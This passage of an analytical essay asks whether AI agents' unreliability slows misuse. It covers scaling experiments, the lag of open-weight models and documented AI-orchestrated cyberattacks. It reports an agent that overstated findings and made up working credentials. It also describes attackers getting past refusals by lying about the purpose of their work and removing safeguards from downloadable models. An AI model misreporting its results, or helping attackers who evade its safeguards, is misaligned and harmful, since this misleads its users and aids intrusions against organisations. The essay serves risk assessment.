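In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, safety questions and bug fixing, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Among attempts at the same bug, those with more actions than the median were more incoherent than those with fewer, although their scores were about the same. The rise therefore can't be explained by hard tasks taking longer alone.

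Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the general-knowledge questions. With size, the remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions but stayed equally incoherent or became less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models strayed less overall, but bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

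This somewhat supports the case for a lasting limit, but less than the word "incoherent" suggests. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, 70% of it variance. The large model counts as more incoherent, but its variance is only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the small model, and it is more reliable in every way a user would notice.

Repeated attempts can also fix errors due to variance. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If variance accounts for a growing share of stronger models' errors, retrying will become more effective for anyone who can restart a task. Hägele and colleagues point out that retrying is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because it usually can't reset what it has changed. Their result therefore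 matters mainly for tasks where the agent can't undo its changes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by contrast, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can succeed on ever longer tasks while its remaining failures become more erratic. For someone waiting to misuse a model, the growing success rate matters more. But the newer models in METR's series differ from the older ones in post-training as well as size, so the series can't show that size alone makes a model steadier. Hägele and colleagues' tests can't show this for base models either, because they used models already trained with reinforcement learning.

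### How far downloadable models lag

The highest-scoring models are usually available only through their developers, who can refuse or monitor requests. Someone who wants to run a model privately has to wait for comparable weights to become public. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that wait using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

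The lag was longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI measured it in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), a few weeks before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so the lag may have shrunk since.

The lag of six or seven months is less than two doublings at the recent pace. A misuser who can work with a 50% success rate on a task that today's best closed models manage half the time has to wait only for that lag. One who needs 99% reliability on the same task has to wait about two years, and the lag adds perhaps a quarter to that.

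### What follows for base models

Nearly all these measurements are of post-trained models. METR's series begins with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were base models and needed a different scaffold, but its recent entries are post-trained. The lag figures also compare post-trained models, and developers that publish one don't always publish its base checkpoint.

The gap between a base model and its post-trained version can be roughly converted into months, as with the scaffold gains. For Qwen3.5-35B on SWE-bench Verified, the gap is about four and a half months in Qin and colleagues' tests, which gave the base model borrowed opening steps, and about 15 months in Yu and colleagues' tests, which did not. On that evidence, a good base checkpoint works about as well as a post-trained model from several months to a year or so earlier. The five base models that scored zero can't be placed on this scale.

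Qwen3.5-35B, released about ten months after Qwen3-30B, improved on it by about 3.3 doublings in the same scaffold. That is at least as fast as METR's series, but it is too little to forecast from safely, because it compares only one pair of models from one developer, and both may have seen the public fixes in training. It is still evidence against the idea that base models don't improve while post-trained ones do. Developers' growing use of agent data in midtraining is a reason to expect further improvement.

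A downloaded checkpoint stays the same while METR's horizon doubles. To get a more reliable agent, its owner has to improve the scaffold, train the model further or replace it. The delay for a given set of weights therefore depends on how soon somebody does that work. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-35B, for example, would have taken a little over two days on eight rented processors.

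## Records of real misuse and of what held it back

Unlike tests, records of real attacks can sometimes show whether an agent's mistakes stopped somebody who meant harm, although the well-documented attacks involve post-trained models. The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

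### An agent that overstated its findings

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points, before the agent began exploiting the weaknesses it had found, used stolen login details to go further, or took data out. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

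If people still do 10–20% of the work, the same team can do at most five to ten times as much as it could by hand. The example suggests an even higher multiple, since a person who spends ten minutes on every four hours of an agent's work could supervise about 24 agents.

The agent's mistakes took up some of that attention. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

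So unreliability did slow these attackers, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much, or whether it saved any of the targets. Some may have escaped because they had good defences, or because Anthropic banned the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation. The two kinds of mistake also take different amounts of skill to catch. Anyone can find out whether a password works by trying it, but only someone who knows the subject will notice that a supposed secret is already public. A state-backed team has such people, but a novice working alone probably wouldn't notice.

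The agent seems to have had less trouble keeping to its goal. The group's software recorded the state of each attack, so work could resume after several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had been done. This supports the argument that a person can supply the coherence a model lacks, although Claude's training presumably helped too.

### Whether later attackers met the same obstacle

A less skilled attacker had more trouble. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. But the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attack routes.

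The attacker's notes record repeated failures, often because the target had installed its security updates or closed the way in. The AI wrote technically accurate plans, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when conditions differed, and the AI-written tools broke on unusual cases. So the model, the attacker and the defenders all contributed to the failures. They protected organisations with good defences but mattered little to the attacker, who was breaking into about 15 devices a day and found plenty of softer targets to move on to.

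The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also regarded unreliability as temporary. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a wiki page that quotes NCSC guidance apparently from March 2026, lists inconsistent results among the weaknesses of AI attackers. The same model could produce very different results from one run to the next, even with the same amount of time. But the NCSC added, "These aren't permanent barriers", and expected substantial gains from slightly longer runs or from people working with the AI.

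By September 2026, the way of working that Anthropic had described a year earlier had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. One activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing access to more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

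Anthropic doesn't list invented findings as an obstacle in its account of these operations. The models may have become more accurate, but the attackers had also found ways to catch mistakes. One group's software retested findings before accepting them, the activist had agents check other models' findings, and a third group used its own lab to confirm flaws. Software had therefore taken over some of the checking that people did in 2025. We can't tell from this account how often the agents were still wrong, but their mistakes did not prevent these attacks.

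One group of attackers tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed, though Anthropic doesn't attribute this to the agents' mistakes. Anthropic also notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an attack can do great harm without a reliable agent.

In November, the FBI reported that ARTEX, an open-source framework for running AI agents, lets even people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. According to the alert, available in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and some had gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. In one campaign, they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

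Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. It also said that the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses and using tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. The main change was therefore that attackers could do more with the same money and work.

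Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had sounded less certain that attacks were rising. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements can both be true if agents were mostly exploiting old weaknesses that organisations had neglected.

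On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". It reported campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that an executive order directs the agency to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't mean that the attackers had unusually capable AI. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), people still pick the targets and supervise the agents.

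The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an agent at work. Agents evidently make mistakes during live attacks and carry on, so for many individual steps it is too strict to assume that an attacker gets only one try at a live target. Defenders can look for the failed requests, but this helps only if somebody is watching the network and can respond within a few hours.

On this record, unreliability has become less of an obstacle to attacks on poorly defended targets, as we would expect if it only delays misuse. It is less clear what stops agents at well-defended ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its records of these runs can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Whatever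 the cause, the stalls may not last, since KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have now solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how many would-be attackers gave up. If someone's agent spends a weekend repeating the same command and never reaches a target, investigators have nothing to find. Suppose incident reports describe 20 successful attacks. If there were 25 attempts in all, agent failures stopped a fifth of them, but if there were 2,500, agent failures stopped more than 99%. The 20 reports could look the same in both cases.

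The AWS case is a rare exception. The attacker accidentally left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server, and without them Amazon would have known about the 600 successes but not the failures.

Publishers also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users now stood out by how they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill. That sample is less selective than the case studies, but it still includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

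Detection could bias the record in either direction. Clumsy agents set off more alarms, so investigators may see more of them than of careful ones. But agents that fail before they reach a target go unnoticed.

Government warnings don't fill these gaps. The FBI's December notice gives no count of incidents and names no victims, and Skinner reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup repeats a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the software in October. The withdrawal therefore didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but some of those panels belong to researchers and security testers, and the presence of a panel doesn't show whether an attack worked.

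### When the obstacle is work in a laboratory

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems because it records everyone who fails. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

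Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

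We can learn little about agents from this result, because the models could only give advice. The participants had to handle the equipment, keep their samples free of contamination and repeat procedures over many days. Over 90% of the internet group also failed, with no AI model to mislead them, so something other than model errors must have held most of them back. A lack of practical skill is a likely explanation, which would fit with both groups rating YouTube as their most useful resource.

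The models' errors still seem to have reduced the AI group's advantage. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as people without it. A novice often can't tell that a suggestion is wrong until an experiment fails, perhaps days later.

More accurate models might therefore help novices more than these did. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its results may not hold for current models. But even a perfectly reliable software agent wouldn't give its user hands-on skill, so a lack of skill could still limit this kind of work after agents become reliable.

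### Why few misusers would choose a base model

None of these incident reports names a base model as the attacker's agent, but this is weak evidence that nobody has used one. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and the victim of an attack usually sees the agent's requests but not the model that produced them. Agencies that identify the agent's framework may not know which model it was running.

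Such cases are still likely to be rare, because misusers have better options. For example, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B are both free to download and need the same hardware, but the post-trained version fixes far more bugs in one attempt. Someone who chose the base version would have to do extra work to get a worse agent.

The supply of alternatives is also growing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued earlier in 2026 that freely available models had become "extremely useful" for coordinating attacks. It cited an evaluation in which the downloadable model Kimi 2.5 competed well with the best closed models of its time on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The NCSC also named "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of access to closed models as reasons attacks had become cheaper. The activist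 in Anthropic's September report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys.

A base model appeals to misusers mainly because it may never have learned to refuse. That advantage is small if refusals are easy to get around. The espionage group persuaded Claude to cooperate by lying about the purpose of the work. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* notes that people can remove the safeguards from downloadable models entirely.

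Unreliability may be why attackers avoid base models, but it hasn't prevented an attack if the attacker used a better model instead. The apparent absence of base-model attacks is therefore poor evidence that unreliability limits misuse. The rise in attacks by post-trained agents also doesn't show that publishing another base model would add much danger, since anyone who could use it already has a better model.

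### When only the base version is available

This changes if a base model comes from a much stronger family than any post-trained model people can download. This could happen if a developer published only the base checkpoint and sold access to the finished model, or if a thief took a checkpoint before post-training. A misuser would have to choose between a stronger but erratic base model and a weaker but steadier post-trained one.

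The table's rough conversions of test scores into months give some idea of which would work better. They are based on the assumptions that the strongest closed model loses as much without post-training as the smaller models did in the experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, and that horizons double every four months. The fine-tuning row applies the same conversion to the three models that Yu and colleagues trained.

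| What the person can run | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Best downloadable post-trained model, general tasks | about 3 |
| Best downloadable post-trained model, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Base version of the best closed model, without help | about 15 |
| The same base version, with a good log format and borrowed opening steps | about 4.5 |
| The same base version, after substantial fine-tuning | about 2–3.5 |

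Without a better scaffold or fine-tuning, the base version would be a much worse choice than an ordinary downloadable model, so its unreliability would protect against misuse as long as nobody improved it. A better scaffold might make it slightly better than the downloadable model at cybersecurity. After fine-tuning, it could be several months ahead of that model in cybersecurity and about equal to it on general tasks.

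These figures could be far off for the largest models. The best closed models may gain more from post-training than the models in the experiments did, in which case their base versions would be further behind than the table suggests. They are also probably much bigger, so fine-tuning one would take more hardware and experience than most individuals have. A government or a well-funded criminal group could get both, and if it published the fine-tuned model, everyone else could use it without repeating the work.

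At the current lag, the advantage would also last only about three to seven months before downloadable post-trained models caught up. After that, misusers would have no reason to use the base version, so its unreliability would matter only during those months, and only if nobody fine-tuned it sooner.
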